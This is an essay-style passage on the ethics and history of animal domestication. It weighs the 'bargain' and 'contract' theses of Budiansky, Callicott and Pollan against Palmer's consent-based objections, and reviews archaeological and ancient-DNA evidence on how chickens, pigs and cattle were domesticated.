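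The tolerant cattle can have a growth rate of 1.05 even if villagers slaughter many of them. If villagers eat 20 of every 100 before they breed, and the other 80 leave 105 calves that survive to the same age, the line still grows by 5 percent. Budiansky's statement that the animals near settlements gained more than they lost can therefore be true of the line, although the 20 that were eaten gained nothing from the calves of the other 80.

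The same numbers also fit a history in which people started domestication. If herders captured the whole population and killed the fiercest animals first, the tolerant line could again grow by 5 percent while the shy line shrank by 1 percent. The spread of tolerance is therefore not evidence that the animals came of their own accord.

Tolerance can spread without a decline in the wild population, so joining people can be a successful strategy even where staying away would also have worked. If the shy line holds steady at 990, the tolerant line still grows to 1,315 after a hundred generations and makes up 57 percent of the cattle.

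The calculation doesn't include welfare. Every figure in the table would be the same whether the tolerant cattle lived well or miserably, as long as they bred at the same rate.

Heffner (1999), *The Symbiotic Nature of Animal Research*, turns this omission into a principle. Henry Heffner, a psychologist at the University of Toledo, was defending the use of animals in laboratories, and he measured the benefit of a mutualism by reproductive success and resistance to extinction. To the objection that most cattle die before they breed, he replied that a steer that gains weight quickly gives the farmer a reason to breed from its parents again, so copies of the steer's genes spread even though it leaves no calves. This is sound as a point about genes. But Heffner then asked whether people give animals a "better deal" than the wild does, and answered that domestication clearly does because domestic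 animals are more successful, which treats fitness as if it were welfare.

Heffner offered some evidence about how animals live. He wrote that first-year death rates in the wild are typically 80 percent or higher, and that even a laboratory animal that researchers have infected with a disease does not have to look for food or hide from predators while it is ill. These facts bear on welfare, but a judgment of welfare would also have to account for confinement and the disease itself. Heffner did not weigh these against each other, and his measure of benefit did not require him to.

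### The horse that would have died out

The horse is Budiansky's best case for the claim that the alternative to domestication was extinction. In *The Nature of Horses* he explains that large animals are slow to recover from disasters because they mature late and rarely bear more than one young at a time. Abrupt climate change at the end of the Ice Age, perhaps with hunting adding to the losses, wiped out horses in North America and brought them "within a hair's breadth of extinction" in Europe and Asia. He concludes that without domestication the horse would have died out, as its ancestors had. Janis, who knew the fossils, repeated this conclusion without objection, and Dickison noted that wild horses survived only in zoos.

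Reed made a related argument about digestion. Horses and their kin lack the four-chambered stomachs of cattle and sheep, and Reed believed that they had been losing ground to better-adapted hoofed animals for tens of millions of years. Budiansky agrees that the horse was in trouble but disagrees about the cause. He praises the horse's digestion and says that it thrives on grass on which a cow would starve.

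Budiansky's dates make the claim less certain. He puts the climatic upheaval some 15,000 years ago, and his publisher dates the domestication of the horse to around 4000 BC, so wild horses survived for about nine thousand years after the upheaval before they were domesticated. They might still have died out later as farming spread across the grasslands, but then people would have created much of the danger, as they may have done for the aurochs. The absence of free-living wild horses in the 1990s doesn't show that the species would have died out without domestication, because the wild horses disappeared in a world where people already had domestic horses and could hunt on horseback.

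### What people owe, and whether it could be otherwise

According to First Things, Budiansky held that humans and domestic animals had chosen each other and that humans, as the dominant partner, were responsible for the animals. In his view, people could go on using the animals but also had to respect them. He added that people could not give up this responsibility even if they tried, because the evolutionary forces behind it could not be stopped.

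The reviewer admired the book but found little substance in this responsibility beyond accepting large forces that no one controls. In Budiansky's view, "harsh" and "exploitation" are human moral terms that do not apply to nature. Budiansky thought it was a mistake to protect wild animals from predators and starvation, and doubted that human efforts would make much difference in the long run. The reviewer asked whether, on these terms, human extinction would even be bad, and found a kind of fatalism in the book even though Budiansky writes of duty.

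The charge is fair. Evolution may have brought sheep and people together without anyone's consent, but farmers can now choose how large to make a pen. How sheep became domestic ten thousand years ago has no bearing on whether a farmer should make it larger. Budiansky's covenant also includes a duty to care for animals, but no standard for how much room a sow should have or when it is acceptable to kill her.

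The dependence that breeding creates is a better basis for the duty than a covenant. People have bred sheep whose fleece keeps growing, so somebody has to shear them. Whoever keeps such sheep owes them shearing for that reason, even if people took the first flocks from the wild by force.

The veterinarian Michael W. Fox made a different complaint some years later, after Budiansky had published a book about dogs. In Dr. Fox One Health's *Science Writers’ & Reporters’ Political Agendas*, Fox wrote that Coppinger saw domestication as "natural (and therefore acceptable)" and so ignored the suffering of billions of farmed animals. The inference in brackets is Fox's, and Coppinger may never have accepted it. Fox does credit Coppinger with promoting guard dogs, which protect livestock and so spare predators from retaliation by herders.

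The natural origin of domestication doesn't show that it is good for the animals. Budiansky spends much of his book arguing that domestication arose by natural selection, which is a good reply to someone who calls it a crime against nature but doesn't answer someone who says that the hens are in pain. Heffner, who sided with Budiansky, noted that parasitism is the most common way of life in nature, so a relationship can be entirely natural and still be terrible for one of the parties.

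Fox used the Indian elephant as a counterexample, because Coppinger and Smith had named it, but not the African elephant, among the neotenic partners in the domestic alliance. Fox had worked in India and had seen trainers chain, starve and beat elephants to break them for work. The elephant is a doubtful example of domestication because, as Reed notes, people have typically caught wild adults and tamed them. But Fox's example shows that people can treat an animal cruelly even when their relationship with it is described as an alliance.

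Fox also objected to Coppinger's proposal to save some endangered species by making them more juvenile and more dependent on people. Heffner later suggested, similarly, that chimpanzees might best survive by becoming essential to medical research. That could well keep the species going, but the chimpanzees would spend their lives in laboratories, where researchers would infect some of them with diseases.

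## 1988 to 2002: whether animals can be party to a contract

Budiansky called domestication a covenant, which people can keep or break. Biologists describe many exchanges in nature without this idea. Bees take nectar from flowers and spread pollen in return. Some bumblebees bite through the side of a flower and take the nectar without touching the pollen, but they break no agreement by doing so. A theory of how cattle and people came to live together therefore has no moral consequences by itself. It has them when a writer adds that the exchange was in some sense an agreement, because people who make an agreement owe something to the other side.

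The zoologist Desmond Morris wrote in these terms in a popular book, *The Animal Contract* (1990). The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott had already stated the idea more precisely.

### Callicott's unspoken contract

In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, Callicott (1988) wanted to reconcile philosophers who defended individual animals with those who defended species and ecosystems. He borrowed the term "mixed community" from the British philosopher Mary Midgley, who had observed that people have shared their communities with other species since domestication began. Midgley thought these communities formed because people and animals could read each other's social signals, not simply because people captured and enslaved the animals. A herder, for example, can tell an angry bull from a nervous one, and a dog can tell a scolding from an invitation to play.

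Callicott suggested, with some hesitation, that people and domestic animals live under "a kind of evolved and unspoken social contract". On this view, what people owe an animal depends on the community it belongs to. Pets are close to family. Farm animals belong to the wider mixed community, and people owe them less. Wild animals belong only to the community of an ecosystem, and people should respect them and leave them alone. Callicott also held that calling the contract wrong would condemn the very being of domestic animals. That doesn't follow, since one can condemn a forced marriage without condemning the children born of it.

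Anyone who describes domestication as a contract should be able to say what would break it. In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, the philosopher Clare Palmer (1997) compared Budiansky's and Callicott's answers. For Budiansky, people break the contract if domestic animals have less shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild, while for Callicott they break it when they make their relationship with animals impersonal and mechanical.

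These tests can conflict. A caged hen in a heated shed has regular feed and is safe from foxes, so her owner may well pass Budiansky's test but fail Callicott's. The reverse could be true of a shepherd who knows every ewe by sight but leaves the flock out in a blizzard. Nobody ever drew up terms that could settle which test is right.

Callicott (2023), in *Enlarging the Ethical Imperative*, restated the idea and called industrial farming a betrayal of the contract. He thought that protection from predators, hunger and bad weather, followed by a quick and painless death, "might not be such a bad deal". He argued that people must keep eating a little meat, from small and humane farms, to honour their side of it, because cattle, pigs and chickens would dwindle to the numbers of museum specimens if everyone became vegan. It is hard to see which animals people would owe this to. Living cattle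 would gain if nobody slaughtered them and, as Salt had pointed out a century earlier, cattle that farmers never breed cannot be let down, because they never exist.

### Palmer's four tests

Social contract theories justify government by describing an agreement that people made, or would have made, to set it up. Palmer found four features in nearly all of them:

1. The contract marks a change of state, usually from nature to society.
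2. The parties give up some freedom, usually in return for protection.
3. The parties are free and equal individuals who understand the contract and consent to it.
4. Everyone gains.

Her model was Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which people live in constant fear of violent death until they agree to obey a sovereign who keeps the peace.

Domestication clearly involved a change of state. Palmer thought the animal contract had a stronger historical basis on this point than some human versions, because animals really did move from the wild into human society. Animals also lost liberties. The species that Budiansky describes as dropping their defences resemble Hobbes's subjects, who hand over the right to defend themselves. Breeding changed animals more than any sovereign changes his subjects, since it altered their bodies and temperaments as well as their circumstances, but Palmer did not count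 this against the comparison at this stage.

The comparison starts to fail at the condition that the parties be free and equal. Hobbes's sovereign becomes all-powerful only after people who began as equals have agreed to it, whereas people and animals were never equals in this sense. An animal also cannot understand what domestication is, so it cannot expressly agree to it. Hobbes ruled out contracts with animals because they cannot speak. People have sometimes wanted an animal's agreement so much that they staged it. Pollan describes how priests in ancient Greece sprinkled water on the brow of an animal they were about to sacrifice, and took it as a sign of assent when the animal shook its head.

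Tacit consent looks more promising. John Locke held that people can agree to a government without saying so, and later writers took acceptance of its benefits as the sign of agreement. If wild animals came to human settlements for food and stayed, perhaps they agreed in the same way. Palmer answered that this depends on Budiansky's history, which is one of several competing accounts. According to *Palmer, Ch 3*, Ned Hettinger's teaching notes on her book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), she allowed that a cat that is free to leave but stays while someone brushes it may tacitly consent to the brushing. But an animal that eats a crust in a doorway consents at most to the crust, and can hardly be consenting to domestication.

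The remaining possibility is hypothetical consent, which the philosopher Jan Narveson had proposed for animals. This means what animals would agree to if they could understand the offer. Nobody would agree to a deal that left them worse off, so whether animals would consent depends on whether domestication benefits them.

### Who gains, and the beings from space

Budiansky had argued that domestic species gained because their numbers grew. Palmer doubted that a species can be better or worse off, and imagined beings from outer space invading the Earth and breeding huge numbers of humans, selecting them for fat, docility and the size of their babies. Palmer asked whether we would then say that the human species was in a better state.

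The example is a good argument against inferring benefit from numbers, because very few readers who faced being eaten would take comfort in a larger human population. It does not show that each of these humans has a bad life, since the invaders might keep them comfortable. The main difference between the invaders and Butler's machines of 1863 is that the invaders have a use for human fat.

Since contracts are between individuals, Palmer went on to ask whether individual animals gain. The answer depends on the kind of animal. Pets and farm animals give up much the same things, some liberty and their wild traits, in return for food and protection, but pets receive these all their lives and farm animals only until slaughter. Hettinger's notes also question whether the exchange is fair. Parties to a contract traditionally make concessions of similar relative size, but a farmer who pays for feed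 and fencing has given up much less than a steer that loses its life.

Whether the steer is still better off depends on how one weighs freedom against safety. Singer preferred the free life, while Budiansky thought protection from predators, parasites and starvation was worth more. Palmer left the question open because she thought hypothetical consent had a deeper problem.

### No way out

Even if Budiansky is right that the first animals near human camps in some sense chose to stay, breeding then changed their descendants until most could not live any other way. Palmer argued that consent is meaningless where there is no alternative. Staying in a country can show that someone accepts its government only if that person could leave. A modern dairy cow never had that option, so we can't infer what she accepts from the fact that she stays and eats. Palmer compared the claim that she consents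 to saying that a person has consented to being human by being born.

David Hume had raised a similar difficulty for tacit consent in 1748. He imagined a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man's staying on board does not show that he accepts the captain's authority, since he would drown if he left. Domestic animals that cannot survive without people are in a similar position, and people have also bred them to be that dependent.

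Hobbes let subjects disobey a sovereign who threatened their lives. A farmer who raises steers for beef will eventually threaten their lives, but the steers have no state of nature to return to. Palmer knew of no other contract theory that leaves one party without any alternative.

She made an exception for animals that can survive without people, as many pigs and goats can. Fences, more than breeding, keep these animals from leaving, but a fence works just as well. If the gate is open, staying is some evidence of what an animal prefers. Hens that range freely all day and walk back to the coop at dusk presumably prefer it to the woods. But that is a preference about where to sleep, and the hens don't know that the farmer plans to kill them in the autumn.

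Palmer thought that irrevocability made hypothetical consent meaningless too, which seems to go too far. A surgeon can sensibly ask what an unconscious patient would agree to, even though the patient cannot leave the table. One could ask in the same way what a cow would agree to if she understood her situation.

Whether a cow would accept such a contract depends on the alternative, as any claim of benefit does. Someone speaking for the cow might accept a life barely worth living if the alternative were never having lived, but would reject the conditions on most farms today if the alternative were a better farm. Either way, they would decide by comparing how good the lives are, and the cow's imagined consent adds nothing to that comparison.

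### Ingold on trust and domination

As an alternative to describing people's relationship with farm animals as a contract, Palmer drew on the work of the British anthropologist Tim Ingold. His *From Trust to Domination* (1994) contrasted hunters with herders. In his account, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill while leaving them free to withhold it. He reported that many hunting peoples see their relations with prey this way. Cree hunters in northern Canada believe that animals deliberately present themselves to be killed, and that they stay away from hunters who waste meat or cause needless suffering.

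Herders depend on animals too and often look after them well. But the herder controls the animals' lives and decides when they die, as "protector, guardian and executioner". Ingold called this relationship domination and compared it to slavery and to a patriarch's relationship with the dependants in his household. Karl Marx had argued that owners cannot dominate animals because animals have no will. Ingold replied that herders have always used whips, spurs and hobbles, and that such force makes sense only against a creature that can resist.

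Many readers will doubt that a moose ever offers itself to a hunter. Ingold thought it arrogant to insist that the hunters are simply wrong about this, but hunting still differs from herding even if they are. A moose can avoid people and live its whole life without them. It has more control over its life than a well-kept cow does, although the hunter gives it neither food nor protection.

Some scholars deny that domestication has to be domination. *Animal Domestication, World History and Multispecies Relations* (2026) presents this view through the work of Vinciane Despret, Donna Haraway and Jocelyne Porcher, who reject the idea that domestic animals are mere artefacts of human culture. A shepherd and a sheepdog can have a rich working relationship, but in republican political philosophy, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, and a kind shepherd can have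 as much of that power as a cruel one. Laws that limit what owners may do reduce that power if they are enforced.

### Pollan's restatement

"An Animal's Place", which Pollan published in *The New York Times Magazine* in November 2002, is the best-known restatement of the bargain. It opens with Pollan reading Singer while eating a steak. He tried one defence of meat-eating after another and found that Singer had an answer to almost all of them. A visit to Polyface Farm then gave him a defence he believed in.

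Pollan wrote that people who see domestication as enslavement project "a human idea of power" onto a partnership between species. He called domestication an evolutionary development rather than a political one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks early farmers set out to subjugate cattle, but it does not answer Ingold or Palmer. They were describing the power that keepers have over animals once they are domestic, and keepers can have that power even if no one planned domestication.

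Pollan also answered those who regret the animals' lost autonomy. He argued that a working dog is happy when it serves and does not want to be liberated. In his view, every animal's happiness lies in living the life characteristic of its kind, and domestic animals can live that life only with people.

An example in Palmer's 2010 book makes this harder to accept. *Palmer, Ch 7*, also from Hettinger's notes, describes a pig engineered to have no social desires and little wish to move, which lives contentedly in a crate. If an animal's contentment settles whether its loss of freedom matters, nothing is wrong with the crate. Pollan might object that this animal cannot live like a pig, but the engineers have changed what living like a pig involves, as earlier breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. Arguments that the pig's own well-being is deficient did not convince Palmer. She found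 it more persuasive, though still problematic, to ask what kind of people would create an animal so completely in their power.

Singer made Pollan a partial concession on killing, writing that he would not be confident enough to condemn someone who bought meat from a farm like Polyface. Total happiness need not fall if the farmer replaces each slaughtered animal with another happy one. Singer applied this argument to animals with no sense of their own future, so it fits chickens better than pigs. The concession depends entirely on how well the animals live, and would be just as strong if animals had never made a bargain with humans.

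Pollan does not answer the objection that the bargain is irrevocable. He accepts that domestic animals lost the ability to fend for themselves, but he treats this as one of the changes that each partner underwent. His example of a change in humans is adults' ability to digest milk, though people with this ability can still live without cows.

### Whether "contract" is only a way to state human duties

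A defender of the contract can reply that this criticism takes the word too literally. "Contract" is a vivid way of saying that people who take milk, meat and labour from animals owe them food, protection and decent treatment in return. Callicott's cautious wording allows this reading. The idea of a contract also helps explain why a farmer who lets cattle starve in a barn does them a different kind of wrong from a hiker who walks past a starving deer, which a general duty to prevent suffering does not explain. "Betrayal" is a natural word for what the farmer does.

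In the versions of the contract that Budiansky and Callicott defend, humans owe animals food, shelter and care, and the animals' side of the exchange is slaughter. This exchange could entitle a farmer to kill a steer only if the steer had consented, and it has not. Anyone who treats the contract as a figure of speech should therefore keep the human duties and drop the entitlement to slaughter, though that entitlement is largely why defenders of meat-eating want the contract.

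Palmer worried about this use of the word "contract". She cited the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that stories of free agreement have helped to justify men's power over women. In the agreement Pateman described, women supposedly offered obedience, housework and the use of their bodies in exchange for food and protection. Palmer argued only that people should stop calling domestication a contract, because the word suggests consent that animals never gave. She did not claim that domestication is wrong, or even that it harms animals more than it benefits them.

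The word "contract" also has odd implications about breach. *Palmer, Ch 3* records that, on some versions of the theory, an animal that returns to the wild has broken the contract, but an escaped goat has surely wronged nobody. When people break the contract, the usual remedy is that the other party may leave, but a caged hen cannot.

The Ecological Citizen's *The eight freedoms of farm animal wellbeing* (2025) rejects talk of renewing an "ancient contract" as flawed and instead proposes a new covenant with farm animals, based on eight freedoms. If people alone make this covenant, it amounts to a promise, and people can promise to look after someone without that person's consent, as adoptive parents can with a baby. Such a promise also gives people no claim on the animals' flesh.

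### Duties that need no contract

Palmer rejected the contract but kept its idea that domestication changes what people owe to animals. Hedberg's *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* recounts the two cases that open Palmer's 2010 book. In 2007 thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and nobody thought the tourists who watched should have helped. In 2009 a family in Buckinghamshire neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died, and people quickly condemned the family. Horses and wildebeest presumably suffer in much the same way, so their capacity to suffer does not explain why people blamed the family but not the tourists.

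In *Animal Ethics in Context*, Palmer (2011) bases the duty to care for domestic animals on what people have done. They breed the animals to suit themselves and keep them in human-made surroundings, which often leaves the animals dependent and easily harmed by neglect. In Palmer's view, people who create a dependent animal owe it care, just as parents owe care to a child they bring into the world. This duty does not depend on how domestication began, as with sheep that people have bred to need shearing.

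Palmer also does not need to show that breeding harms the animals. She accepts, as Salt's argument implies, that being born domestic makes no animal worse off (*Palmer, Ch 7*). Parents likewise owe their child food even though they did not harm the child by conceiving it.

Critics have mostly attacked Palmer's claim that people have no duty to help a wild animal whose trouble they did nothing to cause. Hedberg replied that her arguments show only that duties to domestic animals are stronger, so people may still have weaker duties to wild ones. The philosopher Robin Attfield thinks that people have the same basic duties to both, but that the case for preventing suffering is usually stronger where animals depend on human custodians. The Buckinghamshire family still did wrong on either view.

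In an objection published in 2015, Elijah Weber argued that people have special duties to help only if they have in some way agreed to them. According to Palmer's reply, he found it implausible that people could acquire such duties merely by benefiting from an institution that makes animals dependent, or by sharing the attitudes behind it. She still maintained that at least some special duties to animals arise without agreement.

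Weber's view fits someone who buys a puppy, but it is awkward for a breeder who produces calves and then denies that he agreed to feed them. Weber could say that breeding a calf amounts to agreeing to feed it, but this stretches the idea of human agreement much as the contract theory stretches the idea of animal agreement. Most people also think that a man owes support to a child he never meant to father. Weber is more convincing about a vegan who keeps no animals, since it is hard to say why a vegan would owe anything special to a stranger's pigs. Meat-eaters are closer to the breeder, because buying pork helps pay for breeding more pigs.

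Someone who accepts a duty of care still has to decide whether to kill the animals and whether to breed more. According to *Palmer, Ch 7*, Palmer thinks even painless killing needs some justification. How much an animal loses by dying depends on the good things still ahead of it and on how closely memory and desire connect it to its future self. The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks people should stop breeding dependent companion animals, while Callicott thinks people who let the herds dwindle would fail to keep their side of the bargain. A duty that arises from dependence is owed only to animals that exist or that someone is going to create. A farmer with fifty sheep has to look after them for as long as they live, but does not wrong them by choosing not to breed more.

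## What archaeology and ancient DNA show about who started domestication

People owe care to animals they have made dependent, however domestication began. But Budiansky's version of the bargain thesis also claims that the ancestors of our livestock took the initiative and people followed. In the 1990s, when he wrote, archaeologists usually dated an animal bone by the soil layer it came from and could learn little from its DNA. They can now radiocarbon-date a single chicken bone and compare the genes of ancient pigs with those of living wild boar. The evidence supports his claim fairly well for chickens and perhaps dogs, but poorly for cattle, sheep and horses, the animals he used as examples.

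### Three pathways

Scholars have long disagreed about whether people or animals drove domestication. In *Pathways to Animal Domestication*, the archaeologist Melinda Zeder (2012) described three camps. Some scholars thought people had deliberately mastered animals, some saw a mutualism, and some thought animals had manipulated unwitting humans, at a cost to human fitness. Zeder put Rindos and Budiansky in the last camp. That description fits Rindos, who thought early farmers could have been hungrier than their grandparents, better than it fits Budiansky, who thought both sides gained. Zeder herself argued that different animals took different routes to domestication, which she called the commensal, prey and directed pathways. In *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, Larson and Fuller (2014) used this scheme to sort more than thirty species.

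| Pathway | How it starts | Later steps | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commensal | Animals come to settlements for waste, or for smaller animals that feed on it | They get used to people, live alongside them and become useful; captivity and controlled breeding come last | Dogs, cats, pigeons, guinea pigs, chickens, perhaps pigs |
| Prey | Hunters change how they hunt so as not to run out of game | People manage wild game, then herds, then feeding and breeding | Sheep, goats, cattle, water buffalo, reindeer, llamas, alpacas, turkeys |
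| Directed | People who already keep domestic animals set out to domesticate another species | People breed the animals for a purpose such as transport | Horses, donkeys, camels, hamsters |

The commensal pathway is the only one that animals start, and the cattle, sheep and horses Budiansky discusses did not take it. Larson and Fuller argue that the large plant-eaters people hunted were always wary of humans and would not have come for their waste. But Budiansky says the animals came for crops, and people in the Near East were already growing cereals when they domesticated cattle, which weakens the point about waste. Their argument from wariness is stronger. Reed's Cape buffalo grazed outside people's front doors, but they lived in a park, where presumably nobody was hunting them.

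People could start the association without intending to domesticate the animals. Hunters on the prey pathway wanted a steadier supply of meat, and Larson and Fuller think they may have taken each step to maintain a vanishing resource, without planning to control the animals' whole lives. The earliest domestic animals in each region were commensal ones, so people there had no earlier domestic animal to imitate. Budiansky was therefore probably right that no one invented domestication. Only people on the directed pathway set out to domesticate animals. The pet hamster is an extreme example, since every one alive descends from a brother and sister that collectors took from the Syrian desert in 1930.

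Nobody penned animals on the commensal pathway at first, so they could go on mating with their wild kin, and interbreeding should have diluted any new tolerance of people. Larson and Fuller answer this objection with the example of two North American wolf populations, one that follows the caribou and one that stays in the northern forest. They share ground for part of the year and sometimes interbreed, yet they differ in their genes and coat colour. Wolves that followed bands of hunters could have diverged from other wolves in the same way. Dogs could therefore have arisen without capture, but Reed's story of hunters who kept wolf pups is still possible.

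The commensal pathway doesn't need foresight from either species. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a case that involves no humans, and notes that the prey and directed pathways require intentional behaviour of a kind that researchers have seen only in humans.

### Chickens

In *The earliest farmers of northwest China exploited grain-fed pheasants not chickens*, Barton, Bingham and colleagues (2020) identified early bird bones from northern China as pheasant. Until recently, many archaeologists had taken these bones as evidence that the first chickens lived there, perhaps 8,000 years ago, although the chicken's wild ancestor lives in the tropics.

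In *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens* (2022), Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues reassessed reports of chicken remains from about 600 sites in 89 countries. Where they could, they checked the species by measuring the bones or published photographs of them. They also considered whether each bone could have slipped down from a later layer, and looked at ancient pictures, texts and words for chicken. The earliest remains they accepted came from Ban Non Wat, a settlement in Thailand, and date from about 1650 to 1250 BCE.

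The evidence that these birds were domestic is indirect. More than 95 percent of the bird bones at the site belong to junglefowl or chickens, although the villagers could have caught many other kinds of birds, and a very high share come from young birds. Some centuries later, people there placed the birds in graves along with pigs and dogs. Peters and colleagues call the remains unambiguous in their summary but acknowledge later in the paper that the birds' status is unresolved. *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* accepts the Thai date, while *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia* treats the chicken's origin as largely an open question.

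Genetic evidence also points to Southeast Asia. Peters and colleagues cite an analysis of 863 modern genomes that traces chickens mainly to one subspecies of red junglefowl there. The chicken lineage split from that subspecies between 12,800 and 6,200 years ago. But two wild populations can separate long before people keep either of them, so the date of the split is only an upper limit on how long ago chickens were domesticated.

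Grain probably drew junglefowl to people. Within the junglefowl's range, chickens first appear at about the time that rice and millet farming arrives, and Peters and colleagues infer that growing and storing cereals attracted the tree-dwelling birds to villages. Lord and colleagues point to dry rice in particular, which farmers grow on unflooded ground. The timing is only a correlation, and there is no direct evidence from bones of junglefowl first visiting fields. Grain also can't be the whole explanation, because the pheasants of northern China ate farmers' grain too but, as far as anyone knows, did not give rise to a comparable line of farm birds.

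The best evidence for the centuries before people commonly ate chickens comes from Europe. In *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe*, Best, Doherty and colleagues (2022) radiocarbon-dated 23 supposedly early chicken bones from 16 sites in Europe, Turkey and Morocco. Only five were as old as archaeologists had believed, and four came from birds that had died since the 1950s. Chickens reached Europe only in the first millennium BCE, and for several centuries people there seem to have treated them as exotic animals. The earliest skeletons in northern Europe are often complete, buried alone and free of butchery marks. One hen from Weston Down in England had broken a leg, which healed well, perhaps because someone looked after her. Julius Caesar reported that the Britons thought it against divine law to eat chicken.

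People in Asia had been keeping chickens for centuries by the time the birds reached Italy. Lord and colleagues rely on this European work when they write that chickens took more than 500 years to enter the human diet, but they present the delay as part of how domestication began. Nobody knows how soon the villagers of Ban Non Wat ate their chickens, and the many young birds there may well be the remains of meals.

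The idea that animals came to us fits only the first chickens, in one part of Asia. People brought chickens everywhere else, and had taken them as far as Hawaii by about 1200 CE.

### Pigs

Pigs are harder to assign to one pathway. They eat much of what people throw away, so a commensal start is plausible. In the Near East, their body shape and the ages at which people killed them changed gradually over at least 3,000 years, which Larson and Fuller think suggests a long period of loose association with people. But people also hunted wild boar, and bones from Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel show that hunters had severely depleted both pigs and cattle before people domesticated them, which points to the prey pathway. People in China domesticated pigs separately, around early farming villages, and those pigs may have taken a different route.

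Regardless of how Near Eastern pigs first came to live with people, interbreeding with European boar later removed almost all of their ancestry from the pigs on European farms. Even a few wild parents in each generation are enough to do this. If 1 percent of a herd's parents in each generation were wild (an invented figure), the Near Eastern share of the herd's ancestry after *t* generations would be 0.99^*t*, or 37 percent after 100 generations and 5 percent after 300. At two or three years per generation, 300 generations take less than a thousand years.

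Geneticists found local wild lineages in pigs across Europe and Asia and at first mistook them for signs of separate domestications. In 2009 Driscoll and colleagues listed at least six places where people had domesticated pigs. Larson and Fuller accept two, Anatolia and East Asia, and say that elsewhere domestic herds absorbed local wild animals, a process they call "introgressive capture".

Researchers identified most of those lineages from mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, so wild males mating with farm sows cannot account for them. Wild females or their piglets must have entered the herds. Villagers may have caught them, or they may have wandered in, but the DNA doesn't show which.

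The first domestic pigs may have come to people on their own, but most of the ancestors of today's European pigs were still wild long afterwards, and their line entered herds that people already kept. Breeders deliberately added to this ancestry in the nineteenth century by importing East Asian pigs to Europe, and according to Lord and colleagues most commercial pigs now have more than 30 percent East Asian ancestry.

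### Cattle

Archaeologists can often tell a managed herd from a hunted one by the sex and age of the animals whose bones they find. Herders need many cows but few bulls, so they kill many males young and keep the females to breed. Larson and Fuller report that people in the Near East were killing several species in this pattern by 10,000 years ago. Driscoll and colleagues call such culling weak artificial selection, because people choose which animals die but not yet which mate.

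People had also taken cattle to Cyprus by about then, before cattle bones show any of the changes in form that mark domestic animals. To move them there by boat, people must have had considerable control over these animals while they still looked wild.

The overhunting at Sha'ar Hagolan complicates the claim that cattle gained protection by joining people. If people there began to manage cattle because they had killed too many, herders were partly protecting the animals from human hunters.

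Ruth Bollongino and colleagues estimated in 2012 that only about 80 female aurochs (wild cattle) founded the domestic line. They combined mitochondrial DNA from 15 ancient Iranian cattle with modern data, then simulated many possible histories to see which founding numbers would produce the diversity they observed. They thought the number was so low because wild cattle were hard to keep and breed. The estimate covers only maternal lines, and wild bulls later added more aurochs ancestry by mating with domestic cows.

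On present evidence, the hunting, the culling of young males and the voyages to Cyprus make it much likelier that people controlled cattle from an early stage than that the cattle came to them. The figure of eighty founders does not prove capture, because there would also have been few founders if a few bold animals had come for the crops, just as only ten cattle in a thousand were tolerant at the start in the invented herd used earlier to show how tolerance can spread.

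There is less evidence from outside the Near East. Liu and colleagues treat the zebu of the Indus Valley as separately domesticated, but Larson and Fuller leave open the possibility that wild zebu instead interbred with cattle from the west. In northern China, archaeologists found a cattle jaw some 10,500 years old with tooth wear like that of a domestic animal. People may have been managing wild cattle there, but all recent cattle in East Asia descend from imported stock.

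### The later history of neoteny and the domestication syndrome

Coppinger and Smith argued that animals became youthful in the wild during the Ice Age and only then joined people. The bones of Near Eastern livestock suggest a different order, because people there managed herds, and even shipped them overseas, before the animals' skeletons looked different from those of wild ones. Youthful behaviour could have appeared earlier without leaving a trace in bone, but in that case the bones don't support the argument.

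Biologists have proposed that selection for tameness explains why so many domestic mammals have floppy ears, patchy coats and short snouts. Their model was the fox-breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in the 1950s, which Dickison had cited in support of Budiansky. Belyaev put a hand into each cage, watched how the fox reacted, and bred only from the least aggressive animals. Larson and Fuller recount that over forty years the foxes developed piebald coats, drooping ears, upturned tails and shorter snouts, although nobody had selected for these traits.

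According to *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice*, the leading explanation for the physical changes that come with domestication is that selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that gives rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and the glands that produce adrenaline. On this account, a dog's short snout is a by-product of selection for tameness and need not be a juvenile wolf trait kept into adulthood.

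The domestication syndrome, the set of traits that both theories try to explain, is now also in doubt. Lord and colleagues cite seven studies in which researchers question whether it is a useful idea. They also point out that using it to define domestic animals is circular, because one must already know which animals are domestic to show that they share these traits. According to the mouse study, the traits are not universal among domestic mammals, but some commonly appear. Belyaev's foxes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he started with a captive population. A comparison with wild foxes therefore can't separate the effects of his selection from those of earlier captivity.

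Neoteny remains a fair description of some domestic animals, and Driscoll and colleagues still used the word for floppy ears in 2009. However, it now does little to explain why certain species joined people. Lord and colleagues thank Coppinger for the conversations that inspired their paper, but their definition of domestication does not include neoteny.

Some species may still have suited domestication better than others. Driscoll and colleagues note that the ancestors of barnyard animals lived in herds that followed a dominant individual. People gained control of a herd by taking that individual's place, which seems more like a takeover than an alliance. Larson and Fuller think that gazelles and zebras lacked the necessary traits. The gazelle is the better example, because Near Eastern hunters managed gazelles by sparing breeding females, and no domestic gazelle resulted. Lord and colleagues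 reject the zebra as an example because attempts to breed zebras in captivity failed within a generation or two, far too short a time to test an evolutionary process.

*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* rates animals that took the commensal or prey pathway as less suited to domestication, because those pathways had more stages at which the process could fail. On this scale the horse was a better candidate than the dog, the opposite of what we would expect if the most willing animals were also the most suitable.

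### Dependence without a deal

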